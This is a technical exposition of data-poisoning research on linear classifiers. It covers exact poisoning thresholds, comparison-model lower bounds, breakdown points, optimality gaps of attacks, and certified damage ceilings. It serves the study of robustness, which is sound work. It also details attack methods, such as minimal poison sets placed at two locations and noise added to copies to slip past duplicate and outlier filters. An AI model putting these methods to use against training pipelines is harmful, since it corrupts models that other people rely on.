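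## Which target models can no poison set produce?

A comparison model gives a minimum poison count for one target at a time, and finding a good comparison model can take a search over hundreds of features. Lu and colleagues instead derive a threshold from the stationarity condition, which they can compute in one pass over the clean data without training a model. For linear models with unrestricted inputs, the threshold is exact, meaning that no poison set below it produces the target and some poison set above it does.

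### Cancelling the clean gradient

Let g be the average gradient of the clean points at the target w. Without a regulariser, the stationarity condition requires N × g and the poison gradients to add up to zero. Dividing by the number of poison points gives

average poison gradient = −g/ε.

Lu and colleagues call a target reachable at a given ratio ε if some admissible poison set meets this condition. With a convex loss, w then minimises the training loss, though other weights may also minimise it.

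The condition can be pictured geometrically, with each admissible point's gradient at w drawn as an arrow from the origin. By mixing points in different proportions, an attacker can produce any average of these arrows. The set G of all such averages is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its members stays inside it. G also contains g, because the clean points are admissible. The attacker needs G to contain the arrow −g/ε, which points in the opposite direction to g. When ε = 1, this arrow is as long as the clean gradient, and when ε = 0.01, it is 100 times as long.

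If G contains −g/ε, it also contains the line segment from −g/ε to g. That segment includes −g/ε′ for every ratio ε′ greater than ε, so a target that is reachable at one ratio is reachable at every higher ratio. The segment also passes through the origin. If the origin lies outside G, the target is therefore unreachable at every ratio, and even an attacker who chooses the entire training set from admissible points cannot produce it.

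The thousand points on a line illustrate both situations. For the hinge loss and the target −1, g is −1, so the poison must have an average gradient of +1/ε. Suppose a checker rejects every mislabelled point, so the only allowed signed input is +1. Every poison gradient is then −1, and no amount of poison can produce the target. If signed inputs from −1 to 1 are allowed, the average gradient can also be anything from −1 to 1. That range includes 1/ε once ε is at least 1, which gives the familiar minimum of 1,000 poisoned points.

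*Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) gives a similar account for neural networks, using three nested sets of gradients. The largest contains every possible gradient, and attackers can produce any of these if they send gradients directly, as participants in some distributed training systems can. Attackers who send data are limited to the second set, the gradients that some data point has. If the data must be valid images, they are limited to the third set, which is smaller still. Each image in the paper's tests has 3,072 adjustable numbers, far fewer than the number of weights in a typical network.

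### Thresholds for the three losses

With many features, it is hard to check directly whether G contains a particular arrow. For a linear model, taking the inner product with w again reduces the condition to a single equation. The clean data contribute ⟨w, g⟩ per clean point, and the poison has to offset it. Under the logistic loss, a poison point can offset at most 0.2785, the same peak that limited each example when there were no clean data. The ratio must therefore be at least

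τ = max(⟨w, g⟩/0.2785, 0).

The quantity ⟨w, g⟩ is the rate at which the average clean loss rises as the target vector gets longer. It is positive for every target that misclassifies all the clean points, since longer weights increase the loss on each mistake. It is negative if longer weights would fit the clean data better. In that case τ is zero, and an attacker with unrestricted inputs can produce the target at any positive ratio.

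The hinge loss has the same formula with a constant of 1.

Lu and colleagues show that least squares has no threshold if both inputs and labels can take any value, so any target is reachable at any positive ratio. In the example, the clean gradients at w = −1 add up to −2,000 under the squared loss. A single point at x = 1 with label −2,001 has a gradient of exactly +2,000, so training returns −1. On a small regression problem with two-dimensional data, their attack produced the target at every ratio they tried. The poison points were farther from the clean data at smaller ratios.

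This result depends largely on the label being free to take any value. If labels must be +1 or −1, a point can offset at most 1/4 under the squared loss, and there is a threshold.

| Loss, with unrestricted inputs | Most that one poison point can offset | τ when ⟨w, g⟩ is positive | Points needed for w = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared, any label | No limit | 0 | 1 |
| Squared, labels ±1 | 0.25 | 4 × ⟨w, g⟩ | 8,000 |
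| Hinge | 1 | ⟨w, g⟩ | 1,000 |
| Logistic | 0.2785 | ⟨w, g⟩/0.2785 | 2,626 |

Least squares therefore needs the most poison in the table when labels must be ±1, and the least when labels are unrestricted. Lu and colleagues contrast regression with classification, but the set of allowed labels explains this difference just as well as the shape of the loss does.

### Why the threshold is exact

Theorem 2 of the paper covers every loss that depends on the input only through w·x. At the target, each admissible point has some value of ⟨w, gradient⟩. Let a be the lowest of these values and b the highest. If ⟨w, g⟩ is not zero and all inputs are admissible, the target is reachable exactly when

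ε ≥ ⟨w, g⟩/(−a) and ε ≥ −⟨w, g⟩/b.

If no point attains the extreme value, the ratio must be strictly larger. Only one condition matters for a given target, and the sign of ⟨w, g⟩ determines which. For the logistic loss, a is −0.2785 and b is infinite, so the second condition always holds.

Taking an inner product shows that these conditions are necessary. It is less obvious that they are sufficient, because balancing the gradients along w does not guarantee that they balance in the other directions, of which there may be hundreds.

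Lu and colleagues handle those directions by moving the poison points. Suppose a set of poison points balances the equation along w. They replace each point x with w·x = t by the point (t/⟨w, g⟩) × g, which lies on the line through the origin along the clean gradient g, and keep its label. The new point has the same value of w·x, so the loss has the same slope there, but its gradient is now a multiple of g. If gradients that are all multiples of g cancel g along w, they cancel it in every direction. For logistic regression at the threshold, the whole poison set can consist of copies of a single point, with signed input 1.2785 × g/⟨w, g⟩.

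If ⟨w, g⟩ is zero, either g is zero and no poison is needed, or g is perpendicular to w. In the second case, every point along the line of g has margin zero. If the loss has a nonzero slope at margin zero, the attacker can make a point's gradient as large as they like by moving it farther out along that line, so any positive ratio is enough.

The moved points also have to be admissible. A remark in the paper's appendix extends Theorem 2 to any domain, bounded or not, but only the necessary half of the theorem holds in every domain. Suppose there are two features, the only admissible signed inputs are (1, 1) and (−1, 1), and all the clean points are at (1, 1). For the target (−1, 0), the formula gives a finite threshold under the logistic loss. Yet every gradient has a negative second component, so no mixture of gradients can add up to zero, and no poisoning ratio can produce the target. The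 construction needs points on the line through (1, 1) and the origin, on the opposite side of the origin from (1, 1), and none of those are admissible.

The same caution applies to kernel methods. Lu and colleagues note that their results extend to any fixed transformation of the inputs. The lower bound carries over, but the transformed inputs may fill only part of the new feature space, so the point the construction needs may not correspond to any real input.

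The paper also gives an extreme case, in which a target is reachable either at every poisoning ratio or at none. It uses a smoothed version of the perceptron loss, which is zero for every correctly classified point and rises smoothly as the margin falls below zero. Under this loss, ⟨w, gradient⟩ is zero for correctly classified points and positive for misclassified ones, so a is 0. If the target classifies every clean point correctly, the clean gradient g is already zero and the target is reachable at any ratio. If it misclassifies even one, ⟨w, g⟩ is positive and no poison point can offset it, so no amount of poison can produce the target.

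Under this loss, the zero model has zero loss on any dataset, so a target that makes a mistake on clean data can never have the lowest total loss. An attacker who wrote the whole training set could still make the target one of many tied minima, for example by using points that the target classifies correctly. Lu and colleagues caution that this loss may not be sensible in practice because its slope is zero at margin zero. For a loss that slopes downwards there, a is below zero, b is above zero, and the threshold is usually positive and finite.

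### One inequality behind both bounds

There was no need to take the inner product with w in particular. Any direction u gives a valid bound. Let S(u) be the largest value of −⟨u, gradient⟩ at the target over all admissible points. The clean data contribute N × ⟨u, g⟩ and each poison point offsets at most S(u), so

n_p ≥ N × ⟨u, g⟩ / S(u)

whenever ⟨u, g⟩ and S(u) are positive. If ⟨u, g⟩ is positive and S(u) is not, no number of points is enough. Choosing u = w gives N × τ.

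The comparison-model bound of Suya and colleagues is the same inequality taken over a longer distance. Start at the target and take a step of size t against the direction u, which leads to the comparison model v = w − t × u. A convex loss lies above its tangent, with two consequences:

- The target's deficit on the clean data, L(w) − L(v), is at most t × N × ⟨u, g⟩.
- The most that one poison point can recover, M(v), is at least t × S(u).

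The comparison-model bound divides the first quantity by the second, so it can't exceed the bound from the direction u. As the step shrinks, the loss differences approach gradients multiplied by t, and for a smooth loss with bounded inputs the two bounds become equal. When u = w, the comparison model is a slightly shortened copy of the target, so the bounds from shortened copies rose towards 2,626 for logistic regression, the value τ gives directly. A regulariser adds its own gradient to both bounds and doesn't change the argument.

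This also explains why τ is exact for unrestricted inputs. If u is not a multiple of w, an attacker can move a point in a direction perpendicular to w, which keeps its margin fixed while −⟨u, gradient⟩ grows without limit. S(u) is then infinite and the bound is zero, so the attacker faces a limit only in the direction of w.

With bounded inputs, other directions can give better bounds, and these bounds are easier to compute than M(v). For the logistic loss, −⟨u, gradient⟩ is the inner product of u with the signed input, divided by 1 + exp(margin). At any fixed margin, maximising it over a box of allowed feature values is a linear program. We can therefore find S(u) by scanning over the margin and solving a linear program at each value. This avoids the non-concave search that kept Suya and colleagues from reporting lower bounds for logistic regression. For u = w, the linear programs are unnecessary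 because only the range of possible margins matters.

Only the gradient bound applies to neural networks, because their training may stop at a target that some comparison model beats.

### Targets that a regulariser rules out

A regulariser adds a term that the data as a whole must offset. With (C_R/2)‖w‖² added to the average loss, the inner product of the stationarity condition with w gives

ε × (K − C_R‖w‖²) ≥ ⟨w, g⟩ + C_R‖w‖²,

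where K is 0.2785 for the logistic loss and 1 for the hinge loss. If C_R‖w‖² is below K, dividing by the bracket gives the new threshold.

If C_R‖w‖² is above K, no dataset of any size can produce the target. The same limit on length applied to an attacker who writes the whole training set, and clean points can't lift it because they are subject to the same cap K. Geometrically, the regulariser means the averages must reach −C_R × w instead of the origin, and here that point lies outside G.

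With C_R = 0.01 and the logistic loss, poisoning cannot produce a weight beyond about 5.28 in either direction. On the thousand points, the regulariser barely changes how many poison points a small weight needs. A weight of −0.1 takes 189 with or without it, and −1 takes 2,761 with it instead of 2,626. The number needed rises steeply near the limit, so −5 takes about 183,000 poison points, and no number of them can produce −6.

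The limit on length also improves the bound for models that are close to a target. Suya and colleagues allowed the regulariser of a trained SVM to be as large as 1/C_R, which made the bound from the zero model useless in the running example. But C_R‖w‖² can't exceed 1 for any trained SVM, so ½‖w‖² is at most half their value. With this smaller value, the same corollary gives a lower bound of 334 points when the tolerance is close to zero, which is still well below the true minimum of about 1,000.

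Least squares with unrestricted labels has no such limit, and Lu and colleagues note that every target remains reachable at any poisoning ratio when a regulariser is present.

None of this protects against a bad decision boundary, since a short copy of a forbidden target falls within the limit.

### The same damage at very different prices

Every negative weight misclassifies all thousand points in the example. The table gives the exact minimum number of poison points for four of these weights under the logistic loss without a regulariser. Each column sets a different limit on the size of a poison input.

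| Target weight | Any input | Inputs from −5 to 5 | Inputs from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 6,327 | 6,327 | 6,327 |
| −1 | 2,626 | 2,626 | 2,719 |
| −0.1 | 189 | 279 | 1,106 |
| −0.01 | 19 | 207 | 1,011 |

With unrestricted inputs, the required ratio of poison to clean data, τ, falls almost in proportion to the size of the target weight. For a target weight of −2, ⟨w, g⟩ is 1.76 and τ is about 6.33, so the poison has to outnumber the clean data by more than six to one. For −0.1, ⟨w, g⟩ is 0.0525 and τ is 0.189. As with the hinge loss, a single distant point is enough once the target is close to zero, so an attacker who only wants to cause errors doesn't need to reach the 6.33 threshold.

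The input limits don't affect the longest target, because its most effective poison points have signed input −0.64, which is allowed in all three columns. For the weight −0.1, the best signed input is about −12.8. If signed inputs can't go below −1, a poison point's margin is at most 0.1, so it can offset only 0.0475 instead of 0.2785, and the minimum number of poison points rises from 189 to 1,106.

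For inputs between −1 and 1, moving the target weight even closer to zero hardly reduces the number of poisoned points an attacker needs. The minimum approaches 1,000 but never falls below it. Because the thresholds cover every negative weight, an attacker with 1,000 points or fewer cannot cause a single error. With inputs up to 5, the minimum is just over 200 points.

These limits come from the averages of the data. When the weights are near zero, the logistic loss has a slope of about −1/2 at every point, so each gradient is about −1/2 times the signed input. To bring the weights to zero, the poison's signed inputs must cancel the sum of the clean ones. If the N clean signed inputs have an average of length A and no admissible signed input is longer than r, this takes at least N × A/r poisoned points. Data with a large average relative to the allowed range therefore take more poisoned points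 to neutralise. Suya and colleagues (2023) likewise find that a smaller range of admissible inputs makes the data harder to poison for a one-dimensional model with two bell-shaped classes.

With two or more features, this argument no longer covers every bad model. A single weight can't turn negative without passing through zero, but a vector of two or more weights can rotate from a good direction to a bad one while keeping its length. Some model along the way may be harmful and still have a lower loss than the model with all weights zero.

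A target can have a high threshold without being harmful. Lu and colleagues fit logistic regression with an offset to three points on a line, two positive ones at 1 and −1 and a negative one at 0. The clean fit has slope 0 and offset log 2, so it labels everything positive. Doubling or halving the offset changes no predicted label, but the target with the doubled offset has a threshold of about two thirds, or two poison points for three clean ones, while the target with the halved offset has a threshold of zero.

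Lu and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between training and testing, in that the length of the weight vector affects the loss but not the predicted labels.

### A test on four clusters

Lu and colleagues checked the logistic threshold on a small two-dimensional dataset based on the logical function OR. Each of the function's four input pairs is a point in the plane, repeated 50 times with a little random noise. Logistic regression trained on these 200 points classifies all of them correctly.

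They then took a grid of target weight vectors, all with zero test accuracy, and computed τ for each. For a range of poison ratios, they ran an attack that adjusts the poison points to make their gradients cancel the clean gradient at the target, then retrained the model on the combined data. Accuracy fell from 100% to 0% only when the ratio reached the target's τ. They also measured the length of the total gradient at the target, which should be zero if the attack succeeds. It shrank as the ratio rose, with a clear change at τ.

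The theorem guarantees that the attack can't produce the exact target below τ. In the experiment, an ordinary search found working poison sets just above τ, so the threshold is achievable in practice on this data. The experiment does not show that accuracy is safe below τ, because a shorter vector in the same direction would have had a lower threshold.

The authors accept this point in their *ICML 2023 rebuttal* to reviewers. They write that an attacker with a poison budget below τ can't get close to the target but may still cause a similar drop in accuracy. After one reviewer objected that the paper overclaimed, the authors added "Model-Targeted" to the title and restricted their claims to specific target parameters.

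### Breakdown points

Statisticians studied a related idea, the breakdown point, long before machine-learning researchers studied poisoning. An estimator's breakdown point is the smallest share of bad data that can make its result useless, which traditionally means arbitrarily large. For linear regression with an unbounded convex loss, such as least squares, the breakdown point is zero because one bad point can make the weight vector arbitrarily large.

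Lu and colleagues point out that, under Theorem 2, one repeated point can produce any chosen weight vector at a poisoning ratio as small as the attacker wants. The attacker fixes the prediction error at a value where the loss has a nonzero slope, then moves the input further out and adjusts the label to keep the error the same. The slope stays constant while w·x grows, so the point can offset any contribution from the clean data. This works even for absolute error, which people often use because it is less sensitive to extreme labels, and whose slope never exceeds 1.

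In logistic regression, however, no fixed number of added points can make the weights arbitrarily long if the clean classes overlap, meaning that no weight vector separates them. Croux, Flandre and Haesbroeck proved this in *The Breakdown Behavior of the Maximum Likelihood Estimator* (2002). The condition excludes the thousand points on a line, where the unregularised fit has no finite value even before poisoning. The result contradicted a 1989 paper by Künsch, Stefanski and Carroll, which had claimed that extreme outliers could send the estimate to infinity.

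The gradient argument gives a short proof of the same result. Because the classes overlap, every weight vector of length 1 gives at least one clean point a negative margin. Let d be the smallest size that the worst such margin can have over all vectors of length 1. A fitted vector of length k then has a clean point with margin −kd or lower, and this point adds at least kd/2 to the total that the others must offset. Each of the others can offset at most 0.2785, so

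k ≤ 0.557 × (N + n_p − 1)/d.

Croux and colleagues instead compare the fit with the zero model, which has loss log 2 on every point. If the weight vector is too long, the loss on the one misclassified clean point alone exceeds the zero model's total loss. The comparison-model bound, which came 18 years later, uses the same kind of argument.

But the weights can collapse to zero, and Croux and colleagues count this as a breakdown too, because the features then have no influence on the prediction. They show that adding two points per feature is enough to cause this. For each feature, the attacker places two points at the same distant location, one with each label. Any boundary misclassifies at least one of them or passes close to both, and either outcome raises the training loss too much unless the weights are tiny. With 10 features, 20 points are enough for a clean dataset of any size, so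 the breakdown point tends to zero as the dataset grows.

Both findings fit the pattern of τ with unrestricted inputs, where long targets take many points and short ones take few. On the thousand points, a slightly negative weight is worse than a collapse to zero, because it gets every point wrong, while a model with no slope gives every input the same answer.

In one test, Croux and colleagues added a single point to a medical dataset of 39 observations with two features. As they moved it far away on the wrong side, both slopes fell towards zero and classification accuracy approached 50%. Moving it far away on the correct side barely changed the fit. They warn that a collapse in the slopes is harder to notice than an explosion, because only an explosion inflates the standard errors.

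The result depends on whether the attacker can only add points or can also replace them. Christmann showed in 1994 that replacing enough observations sends any sensible logistic estimator to infinity. This takes as many replacements as there are observations in the overlap between the two classes, because removing those observations makes the classes separable.

Croux and colleagues also tried an estimator that gives no weight to points far from most of the inputs, which in effect shrinks the admissible set. They simulated 1,000 datasets of 100 observations and added 11 distant, mislabelled points to each. Ordinary logistic regression classified 63.8% of the original observations correctly before the contamination and 59.4% after. The weighted version classified 63.4% correctly before and 63.5% after.

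## How does a lower bound show that an attack is close to the best possible?

Suppose an attack uses n poison points to produce a model, and a proof shows that every attack needs at least m points to produce it. Then a better attack can save at most n − m points. This difference is the attack's optimality gap. Comparing attacks with each other can't show how large the gap is, because they may all use more points than necessary.

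### Both numbers must describe the same model

Attacks usually stop when they are close to their target, so the n points produce a slightly different model, called the induced model. The number of points used should therefore be compared with the lower bound for the induced model. In the example of a thousand points on a line with the hinge loss, an attack aimed at a weight of −1 might stop at −0.9 after 950 points. Reaching −0.9 takes at least 900 points, so the attack used at most 50 more than necessary. Reaching −1 takes at least 1,000, so comparing 950 with that bound would wrongly suggest that the attack had used fewer points than the proven minimum.

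Suya and colleagues therefore run their attack twice. The first run targets the original target model and produces the induced model using n poisoning points. The second run targets the induced model, and m is the highest lower bound computed from that run's intermediate models.

### Results on three datasets

Suya and colleagues attacked a linear SVM on three datasets. One of these, Adult, contains 15,682 training records with 57 features each, and the model predicts whether a person has a high income. The attacker wants the model to label one group of low-income people as high-income, a narrower goal than raising the overall test error. The researchers split the data into 20 clusters and attacked the low-income people in three of them, all of whom the clean model classified correctly.

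The other two datasets test indiscriminate poisoning. MNIST 1–7 has 13,007 training images of handwritten 1s and 7s. Dogfish has 1,800 training images of dogs and fish, each described by 2,048 features from a neural network. The target models for these datasets have test errors of roughly 5% to 33%.

| Dataset and target | Points used | Lower bound | Bound as share of points used | Largest possible saving |
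|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, cluster 0 | 1,866 | 1,667 | 89% | 199 |
| Adult, cluster 1 | 2,097 | 1,831 | 87% | 266 |
| Adult, cluster 2 | 2,163 | 1,863 | 86% | 300 |
| MNIST 1–7, 5% error | 1,737 | 874 | 50% | 863 |
| MNIST 1–7, 10% error | 5,458 | 3,850 | 71% | 1,608 |
| MNIST 1–7, 15% error | 6,192 | 4,904 | 79% | 1,288 |
| Dogfish, 10% error | 32 | 15 | 47% | 17 |
| Dogfish, 20% error | 89 | 45 | 51% | 44 |
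| Dogfish, 30% error | 169 | 83 | 49% | 86 |

On Adult, a perfect attack could use at most 11% to 14% fewer points than the attack by Suya and colleagues, which they call nearly optimal there. On Dogfish, a perfect attack might need anywhere from half as many points as theirs to almost as many.

They also tested the KKT attack from *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, which looks for poison points that satisfy the stationarity condition at a chosen model. With the same numbers of points on MNIST 1–7, the lower bounds for the models it induced were 856, 4,058 and 5,031, so the gaps were similar.

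### Near-optimal for one model only

Other experiments in the same paper reached the attacker's goal with fewer points than these bounds. On Adult, with more carefully chosen target models, the attack used 1,252, 1,268 and 1,179 points to make the model misclassify everyone in the chosen group, while the lowest bound for Adult in the table is 1,667. Both results can hold because the new attacks produced different models.

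The same happened on MNIST 1–7, where Suya and colleagues found a new target with about 11% test error and a total loss on the clean data of 3,233, compared with 4,941 for the old target. The attack produced a model close to the new target with 2,432 poisoning points, well below the lower bound of 3,850 for the model induced earlier. A small gap between the number of points used and the lower bound shows that an attack produces its model efficiently, but the attacker may still have chosen a model that requires more points than another that would serve the same goal.

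The paper's convergence theorem gives an upper bound on the count that also depends on the target's clean loss. For a convex loss with a suitable regulariser, the attack gets within a tolerance δ of any target that some training set can produce, after at most T points, where

T = (D + α(T)) / (γ × δ).

D is the target's deficit against the clean model, including the regulariser. The term α(T) grows no faster than the logarithm of T, and γ is a positive constant for the given target and task.

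This guarantee can be very loose. For the hinge loss on the line, with target −1, C_R = 0.01 and a tolerance of 0.1, the deficit is 2,000 and the paper's formula for an SVM gives γ = 0.99. The theorem's upper bound is then more than 20,000 points, even if we ignore α(T), but 1,021 well-chosen points produce the exact target. The number of points an attack used in an experiment is usually a much tighter upper bound.

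### A weak attack or a weak bound?

Suya and colleagues suspect that the wide gaps on MNIST 1–7 and Dogfish come from the attack rather than a loose lower bound. They plotted the lower bound after each step of the second run and found that it peaked partway through. Running the attack for longer would not raise the bound, so they suggest that it may already be tight.

This argument is weak, because the peak only compares models from a single run. Other comparison models may give higher bounds, and there is an easy way to find some. Take the best comparison model from the run and move it halfway towards the target. If the loss is convex, two things follow:

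- The target keeps at least half of its deficit on the clean data.
- The most that one poison point can recover falls to half or less.

The bound is the first quantity divided by the second, so moving the comparison model toward the target can't lower it and will often raise it. In the example on the line, moving the comparison weight from +1 to 0, halfway to the target of −1, raises the bound from 334 to 1,000. For an SVM, each such step requires solving only a few more linear programs. The same runs may therefore support higher bounds than the published ones.

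The attack may also use more points than it needs. On the line, it wasted about 200 of its 1,200 points because they had no gradient at the target. One can check for the same waste on real data by counting the poison points whose margin at the induced model is above 1.

### Two locations, many copies

A more decisive test is to search directly for the smallest poison set that produces the induced model. The two-location theorem in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* makes this search much smaller, even when the set may hold thousands of images. For a two-class SVM or logistic regression, one distinct point per class is enough to produce the same model if the admissible inputs for each class form a convex set. The total number of points, counting copies, never exceeds the size of the original poison set, although the number of copies at each location may be fractional.

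The proof merges two poison points that have the same label into one, whose input is the average of their inputs weighted by the slope of the loss at each point. The average lies between the two inputs, so it is admissible, and the merged point's gradient has the same direction as the sum of the two original gradients. For the hinge and logistic losses, two copies of the merged point give a total gradient at least as large as that sum. Repeating the merge leaves one location per class. For an SVM with k classes, the paper's version of the theorem needs up to k(k − 1) locations.

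Merging can save points, but it can't take the count below the proven minimum. Take the logistic loss on the line, with target −1 and no regulariser:

| Signed inputs of the poison points | Distinct locations | Points needed |
|---|---|---|
| Half at −0.5, half at −2.5 | 2 | 3,864 |
| All at −0.835, after merging | 1 | 2,894 |
| All at −1.2785, the best location | 1 | 2,626 |

The cap of 0.2785 applies to every copy of a poisoned point, so, as Lu and colleagues note, placing the poisoned points at only two locations does not imply a vanishing poison ratio.

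The repetition also helps an attacker get past filters that remove points far from their nearest neighbours, because a point with many copies always has close neighbours. A filter that removes exact duplicates would catch the copies, but the attacker can avoid this by adding a little random noise to each one.

### Searching for the smallest poison set

The KKT attack uses the two-location theorem. It fixes the number of copies for each class, then looks for the two locations whose gradients come closest to cancelling the rest. With the hinge loss, this problem is convex whenever the admissible set is, so a standard solver can handle it. On a spam dataset, the attack reached 17% test error in 27 seconds, while an attack that moves poison points step by step along a gradient took 17,000 seconds.

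To find the minimum, the numbers of copies can be unknowns too. Let p and q be the numbers of positive and negative copies, and let a and b be the sums of their inputs. For a linear SVM without an offset, the stationarity condition becomes

a − b = (sum of clean gradients) + (N + p + q) × C_R × w.

The poison points must also have margins of at most 1 so that they still have a gradient. This margin condition means that w·a ≤ p and −w·b ≤ q. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, each entry of a must lie between 0 and p, and each entry of b between 0 and q. Minimising p + q under these conditions is a linear program. For MNIST 1–7 it has 1,570 unknowns, plus one for each clean image with a margin of exactly 1.

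The linear program's answer is the true minimum for that model, apart from rounding to whole copies. By linear programming duality, it also equals the best bound that any comparison model can give. Any gap between the attack and the lower bound must therefore come from the attack or the choice of comparison models, not from the comparison-model theorem. On Adult the program would give only a lower bound, because 53 of the 57 features are binary and the program would let them take values in between.

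For other losses, Lu and colleagues offer a more general search called Gradient Canceling, which is the attack they ran on the four clusters. A successful search gives an upper bound on the number of poisoned points needed. We can't conclude anything from a failed search, because it may have missed a set that works.

### Logistic regression

Suya and colleagues also attacked logistic regression, using 756 to 3,907 points on MNIST 1–7, but reported no lower bounds because their search for M(v) can miss the true maximum. Lu and colleagues criticise the bound because this maximum is hard to find, and they also say the attack takes a lot of computation because it retrains the model in every round.

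Their threshold τ, computed at the induced model, largely answers the first criticism because it needs no search. But it can make a good attack look wasteful when inputs are limited. Suppose inputs are one-dimensional and lie between −1 and 1. An attack that reached the weight −0.1 with 1,106 points, the true minimum, would be optimal. But τ is only 189, so an evaluator who relied on it would conclude that the attack might have wasted up to 83% of its points.

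The proven threshold is lower with more than two classes. For ten digits, the constant 0.2785 in the formula becomes about 1.10, so the threshold falls by a factor of four. Lu and colleagues mostly report the two-class value even for ten digits, because they find it more indicative of what their attack achieves, but it is not a proven bound for ten classes. For example, an earlier attack, TGDA, produced a logistic regression model of the ten digits at a poison ratio of 1, but they report a τ of 2.33 for that model. If training had converged, a true lower bound could not exceed the ratio the attack used. The ten-class formula gives about 0.59, which is consistent with the attack and means that at most about 41% of its poison was unnecessary.

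Lu and colleagues suggest this kind of check for attacks that have no target model. The attacker trains on the poison set and computes the threshold for the resulting model to see how much of the poison might be wasted. The attacker can then use Gradient Canceling to try to produce the same model with fewer points. This failed in the TGDA case. At a ratio of 1, Gradient Canceling lowered accuracy by 5.53 percentage points, compared with 8.97 for TGDA. A working poison set of that size existed, but the search didn't find it.

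### Later uses of the bounds

Some later papers use these methods or similar checks without tightening Suya and colleagues' bound. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) apply τ to attacks on a single test image. They change the clean model along one gradient direction until it misclassifies the image, then compute τ for the changed model. They use this value to predict which wrong label is easiest to induce, but do not measure how much poison an attack wastes. As a lower bound, the value applies only to the changed model.

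*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) compares attacks with a different kind of limit, a region containing every parameter vector that poisoned training could reach. In its tests, the poisoned models stayed close to the clean one, while the region extended further. As on Dogfish, weak attacks and loose bounds could both contribute to this gap. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* computes upper and lower bounds on the number of label changes needed to alter one prediction, so the gap between the bounds shows how uncertain that number remains.

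*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) instead uses Gradient Canceling as a baseline for its attack. This comparison can show which attack does more damage, but not how close either is to the most damage possible.

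## What limits an attacker who has no particular model in mind?

An attacker who only wants to raise test error can aim for whichever bad model takes the fewest poison points, so that number is the lower bound for the attack. In the example of the thousand points on a line, with the hinge loss and inputs between −5 and 5, reaching a weight of −1 takes 1,000 poison points, but reaching −0.2 takes only 200. No negative weight takes fewer, so causing any error takes at least 200 poison points.

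This minimum is easy to find with one weight and much harder with hundreds. Suppose there are two features, and half the clean signed inputs are at (1, 0.5) and half at (1, −0.5). The models (1, 5) and (1, −5) each misclassify half the points, but their average, (1, 0), classifies every point correctly. The set of bad models is therefore not convex, and a search that improves one candidate step by step can miss the model that takes the fewest poisoned points. Checking a large sample of bad models doesn't establish the minimum either, because an unchecked model may take fewer points.

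### A ceiling on the damage

The ceiling that Steinhardt and colleagues compute for a given poison ratio ε avoids this search, because it holds whichever model the attack produces. The learner they consider first removes outliers with a filter, then trains on what is left, with a limit on the length of the weight vector. The admissible set is whatever the filter lets through. Let v be any model within the length limit. The argument has four steps:

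1. With enough data, the average test loss is close to the average loss on the clean training points.
2. Losses are never negative, so the clean loss is at most the combined loss on the clean and poison points.
3. Training returns the model with the lowest combined loss, so this loss is at most v's combined loss.
4. Each poison point adds at most v's largest loss on the admissible set.

After training on any admissible poison set, the average clean loss is therefore at most

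U(v) = (average clean loss of v) + ε × (largest loss of v at any admissible point).

Every v gives a valid ceiling, and the lowest one is the most informative. If the loss is convex, so is U, and a standard solver can minimise it, provided that it can find the worst admissible point for a given v. The ceiling assumes that the attacker moves after the learner instead of before, which can only help the attacker.

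The ceiling is approximate, because the first step needs a large sample and the argument ignores any clean points that the filter discards. It also applies only if the admissible set stays fixed. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* studies filters that the defender fits to the clean and poisoned data together, for example by measuring distances from the average of each class. An attacker can shift such a filter and so change which points are admissible.

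The ceiling is specific to one dataset, unlike the guarantees of worst-case learning theory, which hold for every data distribution.

### The attack that comes with the ceiling

The same computation produces an attack. At each step, the algorithm finds the admissible point with the highest loss under the current weights, adds it to the poison set and records U. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the clean loss plus ε times the loss on that point. After εN steps, the lowest recorded U is the ceiling, and the collected points are the attack. The method resembles the attack of Suya and colleagues but has no target model.

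The attack's combined loss is below the ceiling by at most the algorithm's average regret, which is the extra loss per step from using the changing sequence of weights instead of the best single model in hindsight. Each new point is the worst one for the current weights, so the loss at that step equals U, and the average of these losses is at least the lowest recorded U. The best single model's average loss over the same steps equals the combined loss after training on the finished poison set. With standard methods, the average regret shrinks as the number of steps grows.

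This result concerns the combined loss, which includes the poison's own loss. On the thousand points, with the hinge loss and inputs between −5 and 5, the difference is large:

| Poison points | Ceiling on average clean loss | Highest clean loss any attack can cause |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 150 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 250 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 500 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

With 100 poison points, the attack is 100 copies of the signed input −5. Training still returns the weight +1, under which each copy has loss 6 and each clean point has loss 0. The combined loss is 600, or 0.6 per clean point, which equals the ceiling, but the attack does no damage. With more than 200 poison points, the attacker can choose poison that the bad model fits perfectly, so all the combined loss comes from the clean data and the ceiling is tight.

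An evaluator should therefore compare the ceiling with the attack's clean loss or test error. On the IMDB film reviews, Steinhardt and colleagues raised the test error from 12% to 23% by adding 3% poisoned data. They found MNIST 1–7 and Dogfish resilient even with only a simple filter as a defence. The filter probably explains much of Dogfish's resilience, because Suya and colleagues, who used no filter, reached about 10% error on it with less than 2% poison.

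A year later, the same three researchers reported in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* that they had raised the error on IMDB to 29% with 3% poison, and the error on the Enron spam dataset from 3% to 24%. The higher IMDB figure does not contradict the earlier ceiling, because the defences differ from those of 2017. One of the new attacks, which builds on the 2017 method, first picks a bad model with low training loss. It can then restrict the poison to points that this model fits well, which a defender who discards high-loss points may miss.

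### Turning a ceiling into a number of points

An attacker who wants an average clean loss of D needs a budget at which U(v) is at least D. Solving for the number of poison points gives

n_p ≥ N × (D − average clean loss of v) / (largest loss of v at any admissible point).

For a fixed comparison model v, U increases linearly with ε, so a single v gives an upper limit on the damage for every budget and a minimum number of poisoned points for every level of damage. The best v may change with the budget, and recomputing it can only improve the bound.

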